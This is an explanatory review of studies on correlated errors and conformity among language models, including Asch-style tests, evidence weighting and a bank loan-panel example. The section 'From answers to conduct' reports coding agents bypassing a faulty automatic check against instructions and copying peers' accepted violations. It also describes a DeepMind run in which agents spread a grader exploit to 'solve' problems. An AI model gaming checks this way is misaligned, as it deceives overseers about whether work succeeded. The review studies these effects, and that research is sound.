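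Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for correlated errors in predictions about real events. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now older models, gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The error on each question was the forecast minus the outcome, with "yes" counted as 1 and "no" as 0. Pairs of models had an average error correlation of 0.77. This correlation was almost unchanged when Spiro removed questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training. By the formula for effective votes, the three models were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters (Spiro's figure is 1.3).

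This correlation overstates how much the models have in common, because both models' errors are measured against the same outcomes. If one forecaster answered 50% to every question and another answered 70%, their errors would have a correlation of exactly 1, though neither knew anything about the events. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

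Spiro also tested whether the models' errors had spread to human forecasters. For 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, he compared the Metaculus crowd's forecast shortly before the launch with its forecast about three months later. The crowd had moved slightly towards the models' answers. But it had also moved towards the truth, as expected when news comes in, and the models' answers were often in the same direction.

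After accounting for the actual outcomes, Spiro estimated that the models had moved the crowd 2.3% of the way towards their forecasts, with a plausible range from −2.7% to 7.3%. He therefore detected no influence, but the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated. The Metaculus crowd was also much more accurate than these models and had little reason to copy them. Ordinary users may be more like the volunteers in Glickman and Sharot's experiment, who judged faces and did pick up a network's bias.

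In a last comparison, the models were too confident of "yes" on largely the same topics as the crowd had been before ChatGPT. Spiro infers that the models inherited human biases, but the comparison covers only five topics, too few to establish this.

### Similar answers where none is wrong

Similar replies matter to anyone who consults several models to hear different ideas, even when a request has no wrong answer and the similarity is therefore not an error. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to a large set of models and collected 50 replies per request from each. They converted each reply into a list of numbers, much as word embeddings do for single words, and measured how similar the lists were. Replies from different models to the same request had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, while replies to unrelated requests scored between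 0.1 and 0.2. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that replies to unrelated requests are a very weak baseline for similarity, because two replies to the same request share a topic and usually a format, whatever ideas they contain. They therefore measured pairs of replies that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was already about 0.7. Some convergence remained, since replies to the same request in the original data exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as these pairs did.

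The original data also lack a human baseline. In those data, 90% of the replies to a request for a metaphor about time compared time to a river. That is among the oldest human metaphors for time, and nobody has measured how often people given the same request would choose it. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out, but discarded it because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

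### Shared flaws or hard questions?

The multiple-choice results have a similar weakness. Kim and colleagues compared the models with random choice among the wrong options, but wrong options are seldom equally tempting. Suppose three-quarters of all wrong answers to a question fall on one option, and the rest split evenly between the other two. Two unrelated models that both err would then choose the same wrong option with probability 0.75² + 2 × 0.125², or 59%, which is almost exactly the figure for HELM.

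Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) develop this objection in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. Garg worked on the 2025 study and Raghavan on the original theory of monoculture, so they are unlikely to be biased against either. They reanalysed both leaderboards with a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and the difficulty of each answer option, including how tempting a wrong option is. They then checked whether models still agreed more than these estimates predicted. On HELM, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative. On the Hugging Face data, it shrank but did not disappear.

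This correction can go too far, because the estimates of difficulty come from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the method classes the affected questions as hard and attributes the shared errors to difficulty. Jo and colleagues demonstrated the problem on HELM. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models' errors looked unrelated, but a correlation among them emerged as other companies' models were added. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement, so researchers have to justify their choice of baseline on other grounds.

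The question remains open for HELM. The Hugging Face result is firmer because those models clustered more closely by developer and model family than by overall accuracy or strengths in particular subjects.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested whether models that write alike also make the same mistakes. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 models' wrong answers to estimate how often the pair would agree by chance on each question, which accounts for tempting wrong answers. They also measured how similar the pair's replies to unrelated requests were in structure, by checking how well a file-compression program could shrink them together. On all ten benchmarks, pairs with more similar replies shared more wrong answers, even among models of similar accuracy. The average correlation was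 modest, at about 0.2. Hard questions alone would not produce it, since every pair faced the same questions.

Another way to measure a question's difficulty is by how much people disagree about it. When Kohli grouped the sentence pairs by how much the 100 people had disagreed, difficulty explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of an independent panel. Difficulty could still be the main cause, because questions that people find clear may be hard for models.

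The bank loses the same amount of reliability under either explanation. Suppose half its loan files are easy, and each model misjudges 10% of them. The other half are like the bakery's, with the crucial letter near the back, and each model misjudges 70% of those. Within each half, the models' errors are independent. Each model is right 60% of the time overall, and if all their errors were independent, a majority of 11 such models would be right in 75% of cases. Instead, the majority gets nearly all the easy files right but only 8% of the hard ones, so it is right 54% of the time, less often than a single model.

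## Conformity: how often models give up their own answer to match a majority

To measure how much seeing other answers adds to models' shared errors, researchers compare a model's answer when it works alone with its answer after it reads the others. Most of them borrow the design from Solomon Asch, who made this comparison with American students in the early 1950s.

### Asch's line experiment

Asch showed a group of eight people one card with a single line and another with three lines of clearly different lengths. Each person said aloud which of the three matched the single line. Seven of them were actors, and the eighth, a student who didn't know this, answered last. On 12 of the 18 trials, called the critical trials, all the actors gave the same wrong answer.

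Students who judged the lines alone were wrong less than 1% of the time. Students who sat with the actors gave a wrong answer on about 32% of the critical trials. Two-thirds of the answers on those trials were still right, though people often cite the result as proof that individuals give in to groups. About a quarter of the students never went along with the actors, and nearly all disagreed with them at least once.

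The effect depended heavily on unanimity. When one actor gave the right answer, the conformity rate fell to about 5.5%. It also dropped sharply when one actor picked a line that was further off than the majority's. A single actor giving the wrong answer had little effect on the students. Two or three had much more, and adding more actors made almost no difference.

The 32% figure may not hold for people in general. *Asch Meets HRI* (2023), a study of whether people conform to robots, notes that some replications failed to find the effect and that Asch's sample was a small group of young white men. The rate also depends on who is in the majority. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) cites a later version of the experiment in which the rate was 58% when the majority came from the subject's own group and 8% when they were outsiders.

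### The same test for a model

The experimenter asks a model a question in one session, then asks it again in a new session where the prompt also lists answers from invented "participants". "Giving up its own answer" is shorthand for a difference between these two sets of runs, since the model starts the second session without its earlier answer and so never abandons it.

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, call this difference the conformity shift:

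conformity shift = share choosing the others' answer after seeing it − share choosing it alone.

One question in the study asked models to complete a sentence about a surgeon who, despite the chaos in the emergency room, remained "____" throughout a long operation. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna had to choose between "composed", "calm" and two words that fitted badly. When asked alone, it chose "calm" in 18% of runs. When the prompt listed ten participants who had all chosen "calm", it did so in 90%. The conformity shift is the difference, 72 percentage points.

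Asch's students almost never picked a wrong line when alone, so subtracting that baseline hardly changes their results. It matters more for models, which often give the majority's answer in some runs even without seeing it. The baseline also limits the possible shift. If a model already gives that answer in 45% of runs, the majority can add at most 55 percentage points.

### When the majority is wrong

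Most of the earlier tests used questions with a right answer. In *Conformity in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested four small models, each in a pre-trained version and a version trained further to follow instructions. For each model, the researchers kept only the factual questions it answered correctly alone. When the models were then shown one to nine invented participants who all gave the same wrong answer, every model conformed to some extent.

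To check whether a crowded prompt alone could confuse a model, the researchers had the participants give random wrong answers, so that there was no majority to follow. Llama 3's accuracy then changed little as the number of participants grew, but it fell substantially when they all gave the same wrong answer.

Instruction training made the models conform less. The drop was large for Llama 3 and Gemma 2 and small for Mistral and Qwen2, which had conformed little to begin with. If training models to please users taught them to follow majorities, conformity should have risen instead. One plausible reason for the drop is that a model that has only been pre-trained continues whatever text it gets. If five participants in a transcript have named King's as the oldest college in Cambridge, another "King's" is a reasonable prediction of what comes next, even though the right answer is Peterhouse.

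The result fits the finding by Yang and colleagues that models straight from pre-training were the most likely to drop a correct answer when a user argued. But Yao and colleagues found that post-training made models more likely to give in to a bare "Are you sure?". Instruction training may therefore make models less likely to adopt an answer because it is repeated, but more likely to give in when a user seems displeased. A model's sycophancy score alone is not enough to infer how it will behave in a group of agents.

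Zhu and colleagues also found that models conformed more when they were less confident. Models had higher initial confidence in the right answer on questions where they never conformed. Following others when unsure makes sense if their answers are evidence, and studies that use questions with right answers tend to treat conformity as a response to such evidence, according to *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026).

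Certainty protected models much less in an experiment closer to Asch's. In *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026) showed twelve openly available models, with 3 to 34 billion weights, pictures of lines, coloured squares and boxes of dots, and asked which of two options matched a reference. They kept only pictures for which a model gave the right answer a probability of 1 when answering alone. When invented participants all named the wrong option, every model became more likely to name it. In some models, the probability of a wrong answer approached 100% with ten participants. In a few, it levelled off after three or four, as it did with Asch's students.

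Conformity nearly vanished when half the participants gave the right answer, so the models were responding to what the participants said. Even one right answer in five reduced it markedly. This comparison matters because there were only two options, so anything that confused a model would also have pushed it towards the wrong answer.

Models conformed more on harder pictures, such as those with two nearly identical colours, but their confidence had no consistent effect. This seems to contradict the finding on unsure models. Each model was tested only on pictures it was already sure about, so its confidence varied little, which may explain the discrepancy.

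### When the others have a track record

*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) introduced BenchForm, a test with 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions. A model first answers alone. It then answers after six other agents, who all give the right answer in one version and the same wrong answer in another. In two further versions, the model has already seen the others answer five earlier questions, just as colleagues usually know something about one another's past performance.

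The table shows the share of questions that a model answered correctly alone but wrongly in the group, averaged over five models, including GPT-4o and the largest Llama 3.1.

| What the six other agents did | Right answers lost |
|---|---|
| Gave a wrong answer, with no history | 23.5% |
| Answered earlier questions correctly, then this one wrongly | 31.3% |
| Answered earlier questions wrongly, then this one correctly | 47.2% |

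Weng and colleagues call all three figures conformity rates, but the last one, 47%, measures something close to the opposite. It counts cases where the others gave the right answer and the model, which would have given that answer alone, chose a different one, apparently because it had learned to distrust the group. This is a real weakness, but the figure is not the rate at which models follow a majority.

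The first two figures probably overstate conformity as well, because they include every right answer that turned wrong, even when the model switched to an option nobody had proposed. A model that answers with some randomness will also change a few right answers to wrong ones when asked the same questions twice.

Larger models generally resisted wrong majorities better. Qwen2 with 7 billion weights gave up 95% of its right answers when the others were wrong and had no history, while the version with 72 billion gave up 29%. The smaller model also adopted nearly every right answer the group offered, so it was copying the group whether the group was right or wrong.

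An ally didn't always help. When one of the six agents broke with the group and gave the right answer, the larger Qwen2 abandoned about 40% of its own right answers instead of 30%. However, the model had some reason to discount that agent, which had answered the earlier questions wrongly, unlike the helpful actor in Asch's experiment.

The researchers also asked two models to explain 514 answers on which the group had apparently swayed them. Llama 3's explanations cited the group's influence in 160 of 254 cases, and Qwen2's did so in 7 of 260. Asking a model whether the group influenced it is therefore no substitute for comparing its answers with and without the group.

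### Six current models and a missing word

Most of these models are small or old by now. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou ran their experiment in October 2026 on six recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Asch used lines because people find them easy to compare. For models the researchers chose sentences with a missing word, since supplying words is close to the task that models learn in pre-training. The procedure had four steps:

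1. Each model filled the blank in ten sentences, 100 times per sentence. Any word it wrote at least five times counted as one of its preferred words.
2. Another model suggested words that the tested model had never written. Some meant nearly the same as its most frequent word, some shared part of the meaning, and some meant something very different.
3. The tested model chose between two of these words, with two unsuitable words as further options. It did this 100 times alone.
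4. It then answered the same question 100 times each after one, two, five and ten participants. All of them had chosen whichever word of the pair the model chose less often alone.

These are GPT-6 Luna's results for the surgeon sentence:

| Others' word | Model's usual choice | Alone | 1 other | 2 others | 5 others | 10 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| calm | composed | 18% | 58% | 77% | 77% | 90% |
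| steady | calm | 28% | 43% | 59% | 57% | 63% |
| collected | calm | 14% | 32% | 33% | 44% | 47% |
| hysterical | calm | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The other models and sentences followed the same broad pattern. When the other participants chose another of the model's preferred words, the average shift was 22 points with one participant and 49 with ten. For words the model had never written, the shift with ten participants was 30 points if the word was close in meaning to its favourite, 24 if it was somewhat close, and zero if it was far. Most of the growth came between one participant and five, and going from five to ten changed the averages by less than 3 points.

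Some complete reversals don't show up in the averages. In a sentence about a surprisingly good soup, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash never chose "satisfying" over "delicious" when alone, but did so every time after ten participants had. But no model described an empty gallery as "bare" in more than a few runs, even after other participants had. Claude Sonnet 5.5 moved away from the majority on the same gallery, choosing "deserted" over "empty" in 43% of runs alone but in only 2% after ten participants had chosen "deserted".

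A larger majority sometimes had less effect. GPT-6 Sol moved 60 points towards a surgeon who was "collected" when five participants said so, but only 10 points when ten did. The experiment doesn't show why. A bank could not assume from these results that the largest majority is the most dangerous.

With preferred words and ten participants, the shift ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. This ranking is rough because each model faced its own preferred words, and some had very few. Gemini 4 Argon's figure is based on two questions, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had eight each. Gemini 3.8 Flash also moved furthest towards close and somewhat close words that models had never written, which makes its top ranking more convincing.

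These shifts are mostly harmless in themselves. A surgeon can be calm or composed, so switching from one word to the other is not a mistake. The words far in meaning are the closest equivalent to Asch's wrong lines, and the models hardly ever switched to them. By that measure, the models conformed less than Asch's students, some of whom still went along with the majority when its line was seven inches off.

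This independence is harder to reconcile with the earlier experiments, in which models abandoned answers they had given with certainty. The newer models may be better at rejecting obvious errors, as the difference between the small and large Qwen2 suggests. Or a wrong word in a sentence may be easier to reject than a wrong match between two pictures. Researchers would have to run the same task on both generations of models to find out.

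The finding on preferred words matters most for the bank's panel. "Approve" and "refuse" are as far apart in meaning as "calm" and "hysterical", but an agent may give either verdict on a borderline file. If an agent working alone approves the bakery's loan in 30 out of 100 runs, approval is already a plausible answer for it, so a few reported approvals could be enough to change its verdict from refusal to approval. The same majority might have no effect if the applicant is obviously bankrupt. This extrapolates from missing words to loans, and the experiment covered only ten sentences of one type.

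Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that someone could lead a model to a distant answer through a series of small, plausible steps, each backed by a few invented participants, but they didn't test this.

### From answers to conduct

Coding agents can copy their peers' actions as well as their answers. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on coding agents. Each agent received a programming task with an automatic check that contained a mistake, so correct work could not pass. The instructions forbade bypassing the check. An agent could submit honest work that failed, report the problem, or break the rule.

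Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna broke a rule 7% of the time when they worked alone. In one experiment, teams of these agents shared a record of everyone's earlier submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. Among agents whose record showed an accepted violation, 94% broke the rule, compared with 4% of those whose record showed only honest work.

That comparison probably exaggerates the record's influence, because the teams were live and a record without violations was more likely on tasks where agents seldom broke the rule anyway. In a later experiment, Vaid controlled how many accepted violations the record contained. Adding just one to a record with none still had a very large effect, raising the rate of rule-breaking from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra and from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1.

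Luna's high starting rate may come from a sentence in the instructions saying that work passing the check would be accepted. When Vaid included that sentence, 30 of 68 agents with no colleagues broke the rule, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and were not given the sentence.

Conformity accounts for only some of this copying, most of which would have happened without a teammate. An accepted violation shows an agent a method that works and suggests that the method is allowed, whoever committed it. When Vaid attributed the same violation to the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it, compared with all 84 when it came from a teammate.

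Approval mattered more than authorship. When the record added that an audit had overturned the acceptance, the share of agents that copied the violation fell from 96% to 68%. In a further experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 violations, but 59 of the 172 agents that then read them still broke the rule. A bank that keeps rejected shortcuts in its agents' shared files may therefore be teaching the agents how to use them.

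A warning from an honest colleague could help, much as Asch's dissenting actor did, but only early on. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents broke the rule if the record didn't show whether a violation had been accepted, and 82% broke it if the record marked the violation as accepted.

By contrast, Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the violation in the 84 cases where it saw one accepted, and it reported the faulty check every time. It also conformed least in the sentence test, but it still moved 33 points towards other participants' words, so a model's willingness to change a word is a poor guide to its willingness to break a rule. The result does not establish that Anthropic's models resist bad examples in general. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied violations far more often than GPT-5.5.

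Violations also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and nothing carried an "accepted" label. Of the agents with a rule-breaking neighbour, 44% broke the rule, compared with 2% of the rest. On the next problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. All the experiments used programming tasks with a single faulty check, and Vaid planted the first violation in most of them.

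### What invented majorities can show about real groups

Tests with invented participants isolate the effect of the reported answers, but they are weak evidence of whether following the majority is a mistake in practice, because the experimenter usually makes the majority wrong every time. In BenchForm, the larger Qwen2 gave up 29% of its right answers when the others were wrong, but it also corrected 56% of its wrong answers when they were right. Suppose a model with these rates is right 60% of the time alone, and the others are unanimous and right 80% of the time, independently of the model. Conforming loses it about 3 points of accuracy (0.6 × 0.2 × 0.29) and gains it about 18 (0.4 × 0.8 × 0.56), raising its accuracy to roughly 75%. Conforming would lower its accuracy only if the others were right less than about 44% of the time.

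Asch's situation, with one person right and everyone else wrong, may also be uncommon. If five agents each independently misjudge one in five bad loans, exactly four of them will be wrong about 0.6% of the time. Correlated errors make four wrong verdicts more common, but then the fifth agent is usually wrong too and has no right answer to give up. The situation is more likely when one agent has information the others lack, such as the letter about the hotel's contract, or when an attacker inserts false verdicts.

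Scripted participants are also poor substitutes for real discussion partners because they give no reasons and never change their answers. The model always answers last, so it can't persuade them. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that agents in real use may not see others' answers before giving their own. An agent that has already answered might defend its answer, or might drop it after another agent argues against it.

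When experimenters invent a majority, their wording can raise or lower the conformity they measure. Conformity fell substantially when Zhu and colleagues replaced a list of identical answers with one sentence saying that everyone had chosen the same option, so some of the effect came from repetition. Invented material can also understate conformity. In one of Vaid's experiments, 48 of 84 agents copied a violation written by another agent, but only 11 of 84 copied one written by the experimenters.

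Live groups avoid these problems but make causes harder to separate. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind run in which 100 agents worked together on 71 open mathematics problems. They had solved 37 in about an hour when one agent discovered a flaw in the automatic grader. A way to exploit it spread through a shared library and later through messages, and within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the remaining 34. Some agents were reluctant at first but adopted it under competitive pressure. Nobody had scripted the majority, but agents got both a working method and an example from the library. Without a matching run in which agents saw only the method or only the example, there is no way to tell how many were conforming.

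## Whether machine conformity is mindless

An agent that changes its verdict after reading the verdicts of four others may be treating them as evidence, as a careful reviewer would. It may instead be copying the others regardless of what they know. How often it switches doesn't show which it is doing.

In 1955 the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two reasons people conform. Informational influence means following others because their answers are evidence about what is true. Normative influence means following them to be accepted or to avoid conflict. A model has no known need for acceptance, so normative influence in a model means only that it behaves as if it had that need, for example by following others more when they will see its answer.

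### When the majority is probably right

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity*, gave nine models problems whose best answer can be calculated. In one, the model acts as a clinician whose patient is equally likely to have appendicitis or diverticulitis. The patient is vomiting, a sign of appendicitis that is right 66.7% of the time. Suppose two colleagues, each also right 66.7% of the time, have diagnosed diverticulitis.

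Bayes' rule combines this evidence by multiplying odds. A signal that is right with probability q multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by q/(1 − q), which is 2 here. The odds of diverticulitis are therefore

1 (equal priors) × ½ (the vomiting) × 2 × 2 (the two colleagues) = 2.

Odds of 2 to 1 are a probability of 66.7%, so a clinician who keeps the diagnosis suggested by the symptom will be right in only one such case out of three. With one opposing colleague, the two diagnoses would be equally likely, and with three, diverticulitis would be 80% likely.

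The calculation assumes that the colleagues judged independently and are as reliable as stated. If the second merely repeated the first, their diagnoses count once, and the odds are even. If both were guessing, each multiplies the odds by 1, and appendicitis remains 66.7% likely. So conformity deserves to be called mindless if a model does any of the following:

- It follows a majority that carries no information, or lets a detail with no bearing on the answer decide whether it follows.
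- It ignores reliability, giving a guesser's report as much weight as an expert's.
- It counts copied opinions as independent ones.

A fair test has to give the model the relevant facts. If the prompt doesn't reveal whether the colleagues conferred, the same text could describe two independent opinions or one shared opinion, and no single reading would be right in both cases.

### Does reliability matter to the models?

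Zhong and colleagues gave each model one private clue and the decisions of one to three advisers, who were labelled as human or AI. The prompt stated how reliable each signal was: 66.7% in the medical scenario, 70% in one about investing in a startup and 55% in one about a criminal trial. The nine models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now old.

Their choices tracked the evidence closely. In the medical scenario, they chose the likelier diagnosis 94% of the time when its probability was 67%, and always chose it when its probability was 89%. Their stated confidence in those cases averaged 66% and 86%, respectively.

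The researchers then estimated how much weight the models gave to each kind of evidence. A weight of 1 is what Bayes' rule prescribes.

| Scenario | Reliability of each signal | Private clue | Human advisers | AI advisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Medical | 66.7% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Legal | 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 | 1.56 |

In the legal scenario, the models gave an adviser's opinion almost twice the weight of their own clue. Zhong and colleagues call this "normative-like" and suggest that high uncertainty triggers it, as it can in people. But the scenario offered the models no approval to win, and the excess is small in practice. A weight of 1.55 amounts to treating an adviser who is right 55% of the time as one who is right about 58% of the time. In the investment scenario, a weight of 0.71 turns a 70% adviser into a 65% one. So more reliable advisers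 did have more influence, though the difference was smaller than it should have been. (The medical weights look too low. They imply a confidence of about 79% in the clearest cases, where the models reported 86%.)

The extra weight given to advisers also couldn't produce a wrong verdict here. All signals in a scenario were equally reliable, so the answer with more signals behind it was always the likelier one, and favouring advisers could only decide ties. In ties, the models sided with their own clue 61% of the time in the investment scenario, 54% in the medical one and 40% in the legal one. The legal result shows a lean towards other people's opinions, either because the evidence was weak (only this scenario used signals that were 55% reliable) or perhaps because the cases were legal. Swapping the reliabilities between scenarios would show which explanation is right.

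Models find it harder to use a source's reliability when they have to infer it from a track record. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested 13 models on invented scenarios in which two sources contradict each other. One source had been right in seven of its eight earlier reports, the other in four of eight. The researchers asked each model which source had the better record and, in a separate prompt, which claim to accept. They then swapped the records and changed nothing else. A model that always sided with the better record would change its choice every time, a shift of 100 points.

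| Model | Identified the better record | Shift in choices after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |

By this test, Qwen3.8-27B does ignore reliability, even though it can identify the better source almost perfectly. GPT-6 Sol uses reliability fully. The prompt can also change this behaviour. In Qwen3.5-27B, a close relative of Qwen3.8-27B, the shift rose from 1 point to 64 when the prompt restated the facts in an organised list and added a rule for weighing them. None of this is conformity in the strict sense, because one source opposed one other and the model had no answer of its own to defend. The BenchForm experiments came closer to testing conformity, and there models gave too much weight to a group's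 bad record, rejecting right answers from a group that had been wrong before.

An agent's track record is a better reason to trust it than a claim of expertise. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026), Qu, Fu and Hu advise designers against giving an agent extra weight because of a label such as "expert" or "team lead", since anyone who can write the label can then manipulate the group. Repeating what a less credible source said can also reverse models' preference for a more credible one, as Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found in *Whose Facts Win?*.

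### Copies that count as confirmations

If a model is more likely to believe a claim when it is repeated, it may be treating each repetition as independent evidence. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) tested this in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, using 80 false claims about invented people so that the models had only the reports to go on. A model saw one news report, the identical text from three invented outlets, or those three copies with a note explaining that they were reprints of one wire story and counted as one source. The table shows how often each model accepted the claim.

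| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies with the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion weights) | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 (14 billion weights) | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

Llama 3.2 and phi4 clearly meet the criterion, because the note made no significant difference to either. But they weren't just counting reports, since ten copies persuaded them less often than three did. Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from a single outlet, so the variety of outlet names apparently convinced it.

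Gemini 2.5 Pro took the note into account but overcorrected. It had accepted the story alone 64% of the time, and three reprints should be about as convincing, but it accepted none of them. That isn't good judgement about copies either. Because models accepted true and false claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, a model that responds this way would probably reject true claims as well.

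The newest models do better, though not perfectly. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on problems with an exact answer. Two sources each issued three reports, every report was right 65% of the time, and the prompt stated how strongly reports from the same source depended on one another. Three agreeing reports from one source are worth three independent reports if their errors are independent, 1.70 if the errors have a correlation of 0.3, 1.27 if it is 0.6, and one if it is 1.

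The correct weight therefore falls by 0.43 as the correlation rises from 0.3 to 0.6. A model that ignored the dependence wouldn't lower the weight at all. The four models lowered it by 0.26 on average, so they discounted dependent reports, but not enough.

The obvious remedy of telling a model to count each source once can backfire. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction exactly and gave worse probabilities than they had without it. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the instruction did harm when the reports were independent and helped when they were fully dependent.

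Zhang and colleagues also found that some models distinguish copies from separate evidence. They kept two speakers in the scenario and changed only whether the speakers relied on the same original record or on separate ones. This moved GPT-5.4's choices by 75 points and GPT-6 Sol's by 42. Yet when they arranged the evidence differently, GPT-6 Sol's choices moved by less than 1 point, so a model's ability to recognize copies can depend on the layout. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), Kawada and Kellis likewise conclude that models are sensitive to "at least some forms of source dependence".

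People make this mistake too. Psychologists and economists call it correlation neglect, and Shao and colleagues cite human experiments on it as one reason to tell models to count each source only once. This is a practical problem for a bank because its agents' prompts seldom describe how other agents reached their verdicts. Five agents that run on the same model and read the same file provide less evidence than five independent opinions, but they look like five independent opinions in a sixth agent's prompt. In simulations in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026), a reasoner that assumed reports were independent became steadily more overconfident as it received more reports based on the same piece of evidence.

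### Group colours

Weighing evidence cannot justify following a majority because of its colour. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani tested 12 openly available models, with 3 to 72 billion weights, on nine sets of questions that ranged from comparing lines to science exams and logic puzzles. Each model first answered alone, and the researchers kept only the questions it got right. The model then saw seven invented participants all give the same wrong answer, and adopted that answer 13.3% of the time.

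The researchers then added one sentence assigning the model to "Group Blue" and labelled each participant Blue or Green, without explaining what the groups were. Conformity was 16.4% when the wrong majority was Blue and 4.2% when it was Green. Swapping the colours gave nearly the same results, so the difference wasn't just due to colour.

The evidence that the model conforms less to outsiders is stronger than the evidence that it conforms more to its own group. The increase for its own group is small enough to be chance, given how many comparisons the researchers made, and far smaller than the swing in the human experiment that inspired the study. Resisting a wrong majority is good in itself, but a model that resists because of a colour would presumably also resist a majority that was right, which the researchers didn't test.

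Soffer and colleagues also report that an ally did not protect models from conformity as it did Asch's subjects. When one participant gave the right answer, average conformity stayed about the same, at 14.1%. This is weaker evidence of mindlessness than it seems. If all participants are equally reliable, a six-to-one vote is still strong evidence for the majority under Bayes' rule, so a single dissenter gives little reason to switch sides. An ally's sharp effect on people probably owes more to the comfort of not standing alone than to the evidence the ally adds.

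Conformity fell as allies increased, in a way that looks like vote counting. Among models with 7 to 14 billion weights, it was 11.5% with two allies, 6.0% with three and 2.9% with four. With three allies and its own answer, a model faces a tie of four against four. Counting votes is a way of using evidence, though a crude one when the model can solve the problem alone. In the larger models, conformity began to fall with the first ally, and went from 7.1% with no allies to 4.3% with two.

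However, a correct ally from the other group made the models err more often. A Blue model facing a wrong Blue majority and one correct Green participant gave the wrong answer 22.5% of the time, more than with no ally. This would make sense only if being Green were a sign of being wrong, and nothing in the prompt suggested that. So on average, these 12 models met the criterion of letting an irrelevant detail decide whom they follow, at least when they had to answer at once. Most of the effects of group labels disappeared when the models reasoned first.

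The researchers think the most likely source of this bias is human text, which often shows people trusting insiders and doubting strangers. A model could learn the pattern without any of the motives behind it. That is plausible, but all 12 models had been through post-training, and the experiment can't separate the effect of post-training from that of the text.

### A vote on which fruit to display

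Every earlier experiment in this section asked models questions with correct answers. To look for normative influence, Bito and colleagues used a question without one in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*. A model takes part in a meeting of 20 people who vote on whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. In the prompt, the model privately prefers one fruit, and the people it has asked prefer the other. In one version, the ballot is named and everyone will see the vote; in the other, it is secret. Because the other people's opinions are identical in both versions, any difference in voting must come from the sentence about the ballot.

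When faced with four opposing opinions, four of the six models conformed more often if the ballot was named. The named ballot alone did not affect GPT-5.1, but it conformed more when the prompt added that the vote would count in its performance review, or that it would keep working with the same people. The researchers counted five of the six models as conforming more with the performance review, and four as conforming more when told they would keep working together. The smaller Llama 3.1 was the exception throughout and hardly conformed under any condition. The larger Llama already conformed every time under the named ballot, so its rate could not rise further.

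The same five models also followed the others more when the prompt said those people had seen the room and noted its wall colour and lighting, so the models responded to information as well as to an audience.

Yielding to normative influence isn't always mindless. A person who gives way in a vote on fruit to stay on good terms with colleagues has made a reasonable choice, because nothing is lost if another fruit wins. The same habit is harmful in a vote on a loan, because making the vote public doesn't change whether the applicant can repay it. The experiment doesn't show whether models distinguish between these cases.

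An addition to the experiment comes closer to testing for mindlessness. The prompt described past meetings in which a large majority had backed a speaker in a green shirt. Three of the six models then followed a different speaker more often if that speaker also wore green. One model followed the speaker less often if they wore green, and two never followed the speaker.

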